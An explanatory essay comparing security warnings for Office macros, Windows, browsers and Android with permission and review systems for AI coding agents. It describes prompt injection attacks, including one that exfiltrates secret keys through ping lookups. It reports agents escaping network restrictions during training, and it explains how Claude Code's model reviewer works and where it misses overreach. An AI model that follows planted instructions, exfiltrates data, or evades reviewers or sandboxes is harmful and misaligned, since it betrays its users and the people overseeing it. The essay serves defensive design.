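# What macro security and browser origin policies teach about permissions for AI tools

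## What a trust boundary is and why AI agents need one

In computer security, a trust boundary is the line between code or data that may act with a user's authority and code or data that may not. Programs need this line because they open content that strangers made. A word processor, browser or code editor normally runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so it can read their files, use their network connection and reach the accounts they have logged in to. A stranger's document has those same rights in anything the program lets it do.

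Software makers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Some of their mechanisms have held up against determined attackers, but others have become buttons that people click out of habit. AI agents raise the problem again because they read text from strangers and then act for the user.

### Strangers' content in trusted programs

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. The Australian Signals Directorate explains in *Microsoft Office macro hardening* that novices can record macros to automate dull tasks, but intruders can also write them to help steal data or lock the owner out of it. Macros once ran automatically when someone opened the document, so an attacker only had to get a victim to open it. Attackers often disguised the files as invoices, receipts or legal documents, according to Microsoft's *Macro malware*.

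A web page script reaches the user in even fewer steps, since the browser downloads and runs it while showing the page. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on how browsers keep sites apart, starts from the fact that browsers handle content from many authors, some of whom may be malicious. In its example, a script from a malicious server tries to read documents on an honest server behind a firewall. The attacker cannot get through the firewall, but the user's browser may already be inside it.

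Code editors can run programs as well as display text, so opening a stranger's project, which programmers do all the time, is riskier than just reading it. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, a project can include "tasks", which run scripts, and settings that give the path of a program for the editor to launch. Both are stored in a subfolder that is copied along with the code. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation warns that anyone who copies the project could therefore run a malicious task without knowing it.

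An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files or web pages, run commands and act for a user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that combines language models with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing requests, known as tool calls, to do things such as fetch the inbox or run a command. The software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

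Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and the agent makes a tool call to fetch the messages. One of them, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, it makes a further tool call to mark that message as read, and the user never hears of the deadline. This scenario is one of 41 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public attack competition designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

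The line in the marketing email is a prompt injection, which is text planted in content an agent reads that the agent takes as an instruction. Researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from cases where the user types the malicious instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a command in a web page or an email becomes an attack only when the agent treats it as authoritative. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority, since the source of the text never had any right to direct the system.

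The amount of harm depends on the agent's tools. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that the planted text can be hidden as white letters on a white background, and that any commands an agent runs for an attacker may have the same privileges as the user. An agent that runs such commands with the user's privileges is about as dangerous as a word processor that runs the macros in every document it opens.

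### Boundaries, and features that only make attacks harder

A security boundary separates code or data of different trust levels. The software enforces this separation, and its maker treats a breach as a flaw to fix. Plenty of protections meet only part of this definition. They stop many attacks, but their makers know of ways around them and do not promise to close every one.

Microsoft draws the distinction publicly in its security servicing criteria for Windows. When the company released the first full version in September 2018, Warfield, of the Microsoft Security Response Center, explained that researchers and customers should know which reported flaws Microsoft meant to fix. The criteria define a boundary as a "logical separation between the code and data of security domains" that have different levels of trust. The standard example is the separation between the kernel, the core of the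 operating system, and ordinary programs.

When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or feature, and whether it is severe enough to act on. If both answers are yes, the company intends to issue a fix or guidance where that is "commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it will only consider the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

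The criteria name ten boundaries, including the browser's. Microsoft intends to fix flaws that let a website violate the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one site from reading another site's content. User Account Control (the Windows dialog that asks before a program makes system-wide changes) and the Mark of the Web (the label Windows puts on files from the internet) appear in a separate table of "defense-in-depth" features. The table lists "No" for both under intent to service. Microsoft reasons that such features have limits by design and that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or another technique such as social engineering.

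That last condition offers little protection against content from strangers. Malicious macros have always arrived through social engineering, and people commonly open fake invoices.

This is Microsoft's classification of its own products, and Microsoft can revise it. It records what the company commits to repair, not how many attacks a feature stops. Data Execution Prevention, which keeps the processor from running code in memory reserved for data, is also marked "No". Yet *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, calls that kind of hardware separation foundational, while granting that attackers have found ways around it.

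The promise to fix bugs does change what people do, though. A researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, noticed a potential way round User Account Control but kept it to himself for years. User Account Control was not a security boundary, so there was "no point reporting it". Microsoft then built a replacement called Administrator protection. Holdsworth (2024), in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, announced it as a new security boundary and promised that any reported bugs would be fixed. The same researcher found nine ways round the replacement, including the one he had kept to himself, and Microsoft fixed them all. Some silent bypasses of User Account Control still worked on the latest Windows 11 when Project Zero published the account.

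### Four tests for a permission mechanism

The browser rule and the Windows dialog differ in more than Microsoft's willingness to repair them. The browser compares web addresses, and a malicious page has no say in the result. User Account Control puts the matter to a person, who has only the prompt to go on. Project Zero notes that what the prompt shows, such as the name of a program, need not correspond to the operation that then runs with administrator rights. Contrasts of this sort come down to four questions, which apply as well to a macro warning as to an AI agent:

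1. Who decides: the user, the owner of the data, or the software?
2. What does the decision attach to: one action, a file, a folder, a web address?
3. Can an attacker influence whoever or whatever decides?
4. What is still protected when the decision is wrong?

Every answer to the first question has drawbacks. Users know what they want, but Michael and Roesner cite research in which people who face too many prompts grant more permissions than they should. Software that decides for everyone avoids the prompts but gets individual cases wrong. Their example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks a traveller who wants to use a specialist booking service, and it still allows the agent to send the details of a traveller who never wants to share them. Data owners can also decide, and Barth describes how a website may opt in to letting other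 sites read its information.

The third question separates two kinds of defence. In Microsoft's terms, a deterministic defence can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whereas a probabilistic one only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Comparing two web addresses is a deterministic defence. Having a language model judge whether an action looks safe is a probabilistic one, and an attacker can craft inputs for that model as well as for the agent's own. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using such a model as the gatekeeper.

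*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that illustrates all four questions. A prompt hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read sensitive material, such as secret keys in a configuration file, and send it out using ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Before a computer can ping a name, it has to look the name up, so a secret written into the name reaches the attacker's server with the lookup. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping.

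So the software decided, using a list its developers had written beforehand. It checked the name of the command but not the data leaving the machine. The attacker could not edit the list, but could influence the model that picked a command from it and filled in the rest of the line. Once ping was running, there were no further checks to keep the keys from the attacker. A stricter list would have stopped this attack, but a rule about where secrets may be sent would also have covered the next command the developers forgot to exclude.

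### What changes when a model chooses the actions

Browsers and editors can usually tell code from other content. Barth explains that a browser grants authority according to the type of content. An HTML page carries the full authority of its site, while an image carries none, whatever it depicts. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same stream of text. Microsoft warns that images and sound recordings can also carry prompt injections. Visual Studio Code therefore switches agents off in any folder the user has not trusted, since an agent might pull any file there into the text the model reads.

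In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the input to the database separately from the command, so that it is never executed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may have no such fix. A model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text), and it has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. David C's advice is to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has.

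Developers try to train models to distinguish instructions from data, or mark untrusted text so that the model will ignore commands inside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade them. The conjecture is unproven, but the record the paper cites, which goes back to attacks on image classifiers, supports it. Perfect separation would also create a problem, because users want agents to follow some instructions found in data, such as documentation that explains how to use a new service.

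The other difference is that nobody knows in advance what the program will do. An Android app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and show the list at installation. An agent gets its task in conversation, often in vague terms, and works out the steps as it goes. Michael and Roesner add that agents are nondeterministic, so the same request may lead to different steps each time. Agents can also cause harm without an outside attacker directing them. During OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared package service to get round network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

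Both differences are reasons to place the boundary where the agent's requests meet files, commands and the network, rather than inside the model. Many agents have no such boundary. In the designs that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines, the model, tools, memory and file access all run in one trust domain, and the security policy may be only a natural-language instruction. An operating system, by contrast, checks a program's requests from outside the program.

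In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates flaws by their consequences. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without any click from the victim. If the attacker only influences what the model writes, Microsoft treats this as a content issue.

Windows has begun to apply the older boundaries to agents. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft introduced a contained workspace for agents and promised to defend it under the servicing criteria. Each agent gets its own account and works in a separate Windows session, and the boundaries between users and between sessions are both on the list of ten. However, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the preview gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents,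 Downloads and Pictures. The separate account therefore does not protect the files there if an injection succeeds. In later preview builds, Windows asks for consent by default before an agent reaches those folders, so the user again decides whether to allow access.

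## Warnings that ask for consent: macros, Windows and browsers

A consent prompt is a dialog that lets a risky action go ahead if the user agrees. Software makers use one when their program can detect a risk but cannot determine whether the action is harmful. Word, for example, can detect that a document contains a macro, but not whether the macro formats invoices or steals passwords. The person who opened the document may know who sent it and why, so the program shows a prompt and lets that person decide.

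Asking the user for permission makes sense only if the user notices the prompt, understands it, and knows something about the situation that the software does not. The attacker must also be unable to influence the answer. If any of these conditions fails, a click on "yes" is very weak evidence that the action is safe.

*Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues of how people install phone apps, uses a similar chain of steps, taken from research on warnings. The user must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, be motivated to act on it, and then act. If any step fails, the later ones don't matter. The chain leaves out the attacker, who may be able to communicate with the user while the warning is still on the screen.

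In the 2009 blog post *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security*, Schneier argues that developers often put up a warning because they do not know what to do and would rather not decide. Users without the information or expertise cannot decide either.

### From the first macro viruses to "Enable Content"

Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) traces how macro viruses overturned the common belief, held until the mid-1990s, that a computer could catch a virus only from a program file. In 1994 a researcher, Joel McNamara, wrote the first macro virus as a demonstration and kept it secret. The next year an unknown author released Concept, a Word macro virus that did nothing worse than display a strange dialog box. By late 1997 Concept reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, and it had also got onto Microsoft's own CDs.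 According to the security company Sophos, Microsoft avoided the word "virus" and called it a "prank macro".

Microsoft's early remedy was ScanProt, a tool for older versions of Word that scanned only for the Concept virus, according to *WD*, a Microsoft support article on macro viruses. Word 7.0a introduced a more general approach by warning users about any document that contained macros and letting them decide what to do.

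Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* describes the Office 97 warning, a dialog that Word, Excel and PowerPoint could show before opening a file that contained macros. In Word 97, the dialog included the sentence "Some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer" (Virus Bulletin, 1999). The default option was to disable the macros.

This dialog was hard to overlook because users had to respond to it before they could reach the document. It did not always appear, though. Microsoft's 1999 *Security Bulletin* describes a gap in Word 97 that allowed macros in a linked template to run without warning if the document itself had no macros. Microsoft released a patch.

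The dialog gave people little useful information. A help page in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Word* series explained that the warning meant only that a macro existed, which was not necessarily a virus. According to *WD97*, another support article, from Microsoft, the warning could also appear after someone had deleted a file's macros, because some of their storage components remained. The warning text the article reproduces left the decision to users, who were to click "Enable Macros" if they were sure the document came from a trusted source.

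That advice depended on people being able to tell a trustworthy document by its sender. In 1999 the Melissa virus mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list, so the infected document arrived from someone the recipient knew. Check Point Research puts the reported damage at $1.1 billion. Microsoft's later advice, in *Protect yourself from macro viruses*, is nearly the opposite of the old dialog's. It warns people not to enable a file's content unless they know exactly what that content does, even if the file seems to come from someone they trust, and few recipients of a spreadsheet could know that.

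Macro viruses became rare after 2000. Slashdot's *How a Bad UI Decision From Microsoft Helped Macro Malware*, a 2016 summary of a news story, credits the warning dialog in Office 97. Check Point Research instead credits a change in the attackers, who had begun to work for money and found that macros could not record keystrokes or intercept web traffic. The dialog may have helped, but Check Point's explanation looks better because the Melissa virus spread two years after Concept's peak, when Word 97 already had the warning.

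In Office 2007, Microsoft made the warning less intrusive by replacing the dialog with a notification bar above the document. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* gives productivity as the reason, since people could now start working in a file without first answering the warning. Users now had to click the bar to read the explanation of the risk. Indiana University's *What is Microsoft Word's macro virus protection tool* lists four settings that administrators could choose from, ranging from disabling all macros silently to enabling all of them. One setting disabled macros but notified the user, who could then turn them on.

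Office 2010 added Protected View, which let people read a risky document without making a security decision. To edit the document, they had to click to allow editing. If it contained macros, a Message Bar then offered an "Enable Content" button. Once they clicked it, Office did not ask about the file's active content again, according to Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010*. Slashdot's summary blames the bar and the button for the return of macro malware.

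By then, attackers had also learned that a macro did not have to do the damage itself, since a short one could download and start an ordinary malicious program. And if the reader had to press a button before the macro would run, the attackers could ask them to press it. Check Point Research calls this trick "CVE-0", a joke on the catalogue numbers that identify software flaws, because no update can fix it.

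Attackers used the document itself to persuade readers to enable macros. Tripwire, a security company, reproduces a typical lure, which claims that the document's contents are protected and tells the reader to click "Enable Editing" on the yellow bar, then "Enable Content", to view them. Microsoft's warning appeared in a thin strip at the top of the window. Attackers knew what the buttons would be called and could use the whole page below to supply the explanation that the strip left out. Readers who followed the instructions had noticed the warning, but they believed that the button would show them an invoice or a court summons.

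Tens of thousands of people fell for this trick. Starting in early 2015, Check Point Research searched for such documents by reading the text in their images. It found hundreds of thousands, mostly downloaders for the Emotet malware family. Some attackers responded by distorting the images enough to defeat text recognition while keeping them legible to people. Microsoft kept the single button until 2022, when it announced that Office would block macros from the internet by default.

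### User Account Control and its 91% approval rate

In Windows Vista, Microsoft extended the consent prompt to the whole operating system. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, wrote in the 2008 post *User Account Control* that about 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, not counting those in companies or in homes with parental controls. Any program the owner started on such a machine could therefore change anything on it.

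Vista gave these owners two sets of credentials at login, one limited and one with full rights. Programs ran with the limited set. When a program needed full rights, Windows dimmed the screen, switched to a separate "secure desktop" and asked for approval. Malicious software could not imitate the prompt there, but the secure desktop did not stop an attacker from persuading a person to click the real button, as the macro authors did.

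Microsoft collected data from customers who had agreed to share it. In the first months after Vista's release, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions. A session lasted from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Downloading a file through Internet Explorer often produced two prompts in a row because the browser had its own warning. Administrators at home approved 89% of prompts in Vista, and 91% after Service Pack 1, its first major update.

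An 89% approval rate does not prove carelessness. If malware caused one prompt in a thousand, a perfectly informed administrator would approve 99.9% of them, and 89% would look overcautious. But Fathi also reports a laboratory study that makes it hard to believe people were making informed choices. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the dialog, and some did not remember seeing one at all. Fathi admits concern that people were responding out of habit, and adds that many would call this entirely predictable.

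Microsoft then tested new designs that showed where a file came from, highlighted verified publishers and worded the question more clearly. With these, 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared. This large improvement in comprehension shows that Microsoft's earlier designs had caused much of the confusion. But Fathi doesn't say how many people took part or give any figure for whether they made better decisions. Someone who understands that an installer requests administrator rights may still not know whether the installer is safe.

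The post reports that the number of different applications and tasks causing prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 in the early months to 168,149 in August 2008. Developers had long written programs that needlessly required administrator rights, and they rewrote them once each unnecessary request interrupted their customers. The share of sessions with a prompt also fell, from 50% to 33%, though Fathi notes that part of this may come from people installing less software as their machines age.

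User Account Control improved security by making programs that requested unnecessary administrator rights annoying to use, which gave developers a reason to stop requesting them. A program without those rights does less damage if someone takes it over, whether or not the user ever reads a dialog. This works only on developers who want to keep their customers happy, which gives malware authors no reason to request less.

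Windows 7 cut the prompts further. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a January 2009 update, describes four levels of notification, from a prompt at every system change to none at all. Vista had used the strictest level. The new default prompted only when a program tried to make changes, not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft hoped people would pay more attention to the prompts that remained. Later that year, Schneier similarly argued that Vista's warnings were almost always false alarms, which people could ignore without suffering for it.

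### How attention wears off

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that is repeated and seldom matters. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) draws on a theory that the brain builds a mental model of something it has seen before and compares each new sight with that model. If the two match, the response weakens and the person relies on the model, without deciding to ignore the warning. After a break, the model fades and some of the response returns.

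Earlier research had mostly inferred habituation from behaviour. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) looked for it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each exposure. *Users Aren’t (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues) found a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, and concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works rather than a sign of carelessness.

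These experiments took place in single sessions, so Vance and colleagues followed 15 people for a working week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 20 warnings that never changed and 20 "polymorphic" ones, whose appearance the researchers varied between showings by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making the warning jiggle or zoom. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered slightly overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, which was slower for the polymorphic warnings.

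The second experiment by Vance and colleagues addressed two problems with the scanner study: people don't normally see 160 warnings a day inside a scanner, and rating pictures of warnings is not the same as obeying them. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were forbidden, including recording from the microphone at any time and selling the user's browsing data. The students first had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions, and they were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

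The 102 students who took part for at least a week saw 7,248 warnings, fewer than five a day each. They rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission at the start and 64% by the end. The final rate was 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

In the researchers' statistical model, each warning had a small effect, but the effects added up. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a student rejects a risky app. For warnings that never changed, *p* started at about 89%, and each warning lowered the log-odds by 0.027. The average student saw about 71 warnings, enough to bring *p* down to about 54%. A rest of a day or more raised the log-odds by 0.787, reversing the effect of roughly 29 warnings.

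At least some of this decline seems to come from the sameness of the warnings, because the group with changing warnings did 21 percentage points better. The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, since the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. That would be sensible learning rather than habituation, but both groups had the same chance to learn it. Lack of understanding cannot explain the decline, because the students had passed the quiz. A flood of false alarms cannot explain it either, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

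Habituation also means that people tend to miss new information in a familiar dialog. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### What people understood about phone permissions

Android's designers tried to avoid habituation. When Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the system in 2011, Android listed all of an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, rather than interrupting people while they used the app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without revealing that the study was about security.

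Only 17% of the people in each group looked at the permissions. In the coffee shop, ten of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess did not know that the page listed permissions. Another ten knew but did not look, and three of those volunteered that they used to look and had stopped. About 90% of apps asked for permissions, so people had stopped noticing the list even though it did not interrupt them.

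Those who did read the list often misread it. The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and 3% of respondents got all three right. Many seem to have relied on the headings, which were in much larger type than the details. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls.

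The researchers also asked the coffee shop participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One participant who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. To answer "no", a person has to know that Android has a separate permission for text messages and that this app does not have it. Android had 134 permissions at the time.

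The results for behaviour are more encouraging on the surface. In the survey, 57% claimed to have turned down an app at some point because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, only five of the 25 could provide them, and two of the five did very badly when asked to explain permissions. Only two of all 25 participants, or 8%, paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them. (The sample is far too small for an exact rate, but the survey gives no reason to think it much higher.)

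Felt and colleagues do not call the system a complete failure, because a fifth of the participants were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well, and such people can write reviews that warn everyone else. Six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Users who pay attention to permissions can therefore protect people who never read a permission list, but this requires many users to encounter the same app and enough time for one of them to complain.

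### Browser warnings that people obeyed

By 2013 many security researchers had concluded that users ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this by measuring how people responded to 25.4 million full-page warnings during real browsing. The data came from anonymised usage reports that Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users had agreed to share.

Two kinds of warning appeared when a site was on Google's list of pages that spread malware or impersonate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). The third kind concerned SSL, which encrypts a connection and lets the browser check a site's identity by its certificate. That check fails if someone is intercepting the connection, but also if the site's owner has set up the server badly or let the certificate expire.

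| Warning | Users who continued to the site | False alarms | Clicks needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.2% | Very few | 1 |
| Firefox, phishing | 9.1% | Very few | 1 |
| Chrome, phishing | 18.0% | Very few | 2 |
| Chrome, malware | 23.2% | Very few | 2 |
| Firefox, SSL | 33.0% | Common | 3 |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% | Common | 1 |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. In most earlier laboratory tests of SSL warnings, more than half of the participants clicked through. Those studies tested older designs, and the laboratory setting distorted the results. In one of them, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

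The field data are limited too, because they cover only people who volunteered to share usage reports, and the Firefox SSL figure rests on about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions. Even so, the contrast with User Account Control is striking. The obvious possible explanations are differences in how accurate the warnings are, how rarely they appear and how much effort it takes to get past them.

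Accuracy is the best-supported explanation for why people ignore some warnings more than others. Within each browser, people ignored the error-prone SSL warning at least three times as often as the reliable malware and phishing warnings (three to four times in Chrome). Comparing warnings within a browser keeps the audience roughly constant. Differences between the browsers' malware warnings also support this explanation. The share of people who ignored Chrome's swung between 11% and 25% from week to week, while Firefox's hardly moved. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site, whereas Firefox blocked only that part and showed no warning. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users disbelieved the warning, even though it was correct, when it appeared on a well-known site they trusted.

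The evidence on rarity is more mixed. The most common error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people ignored it 82% of the time. They ignored expired certificates, the least common of the three main errors, 57% of the time. They also dismissed the common error faster, with half of the clicks coming within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 for expired certificates. This fits habituation, as Akhawe and Felt say, but the errors differ in more than frequency. An expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, which may surprise people into reading the warning.

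In their data, Chrome recorded 16.7 million SSL warnings on 4.5 million installations, or 3.7 for each installation that showed any. For malware warnings, the figure was 2.8. That difference is small compared with the difference in how often people went ahead, which was 70% for SSL warnings and 23% for malware warnings. So rarity cannot be the main reason Chrome's malware warning did better than its SSL warning. It may still explain much of the difference between browser warnings, which most people saw a few times a month, and Vista's prompts, which appeared in half of all sessions.

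Extra clicks did little to deter users. Chrome's designers put the option to bypass the malware warning behind an "Advanced" link because they expected the extra step to discourage people, yet Chrome users bypassed the warning more often than Firefox users, who needed only one click. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks made the third. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as they have to. Akhawe and Felt acknowledge that requiring much more effort might still deter them.

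Firefox's SSL warning held back far more people than Chrome's, but the three clicks needed to get past it are probably not the reason. Unlike Chrome, Firefox remembered exceptions by default. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times sees two warnings in Firefox and ignores one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same person sees ten and ignores nine, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked people from getting past SSL errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

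Design explains some of the rest. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes a follow-up in which researchers tested six versions of the warning on Chrome users, varying the images, extra steps and style. Google later released a redesigned warning that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, although certificates were no more reliable than before.

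The malware and phishing warnings had another advantage, which may matter more than the others. Google had already judged the site dangerous, and the browser clearly recommended leaving, so the user did not have to work out the risk. The user's consent was needed only to overrule a rare mistake. A macro warning or a Vista prompt came with no such judgement, so the user had to make one. An AI agent that asks before every tool call usually leaves its user in the same position, because most of the requests are harmless and nothing distinguishes the bad one.

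Technical expertise may help less than one would hope. On Firefox, 35% of Linux users ignored phishing warnings, compared with 9% of Windows users, though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a rough sign of technical skill, but they did not check this assumption. The pattern also reversed for Chrome's malware warning. They suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers' security or find warnings patronising. Programmers who use coding agents could well feel the same about a request to run a command.

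## Approving an agent's actions one by one, by a person or by a model

The consent prompts in coding agents come from older software. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and waits for the user to agree. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often. It works inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, and in a common setting that OpenAI describes, it asks only when it needs to go beyond that limit.

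An approval prompt shows the command, but that doesn't necessarily show the user what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The user had to approve a dense line of shell script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. Short commands can be just as opaque. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever that script contains.

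Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with the user's review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). People rarely report agents that work properly, so these counts show how approval fails but not how often. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

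### How allow rules build up

Most prompts also offer a way to avoid later ones. Codex's prompt for the one-word edit included the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which covers later edits made with the same tool. This is a standing grant, a permission given once that also covers later actions. Claude Code calls such grants allow rules. A narrow rule might let the agent run a project's tests, while a broad one might let it run any Python code. Because Python code can delete files, read passwords and open network connections, the broad rule permits nearly everything.

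Broad allow rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Rules allowing any command accounted for 5%, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, but Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

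OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no restrictions.

Rules that forbid actions have the opposite weakness. They match the text of a command, but the same action can be written in many ways. If a user blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete them with a Python function. In 52 of their reports, Zhong and colleagues blame filters that checked the command rather than its effect.

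### Claude Code's auto mode

A model reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic first offered one, auto mode, as a research preview described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code use it by default on every plan.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits skip review because the user can inspect them with version control, which stores earlier versions of a project. However, version control restores only what someone has saved to it, and some of the losses that Zhong and colleagues collected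 were of unsaved work. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to helper agents. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip review.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the agent is about to send passwords to an unknown address and that the user did not ask for this.

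The reviewer does not see the agent's explanations or the tool results, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic added the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. When it was shown only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

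Withholding tool results from the reviewer partly answers the objection that an attacker can write text for the reviewer as well as for the agent. The attacker's words no longer reach the reviewer directly, but they can still shape the command the agent writes, which the reviewer reads. A separate detector therefore scans incoming content for injections and, when it finds a likely one, adds a warning to what the agent reads.

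The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it removes false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. With both stages, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people would soon go back to switching off the checks if the reviewer stopped one ordinary action in twelve.

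The reviewer works from a written policy with more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending data to outsiders and disabling logs. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action, and Anthropic tells it to read requests narrowly. For example, "Clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

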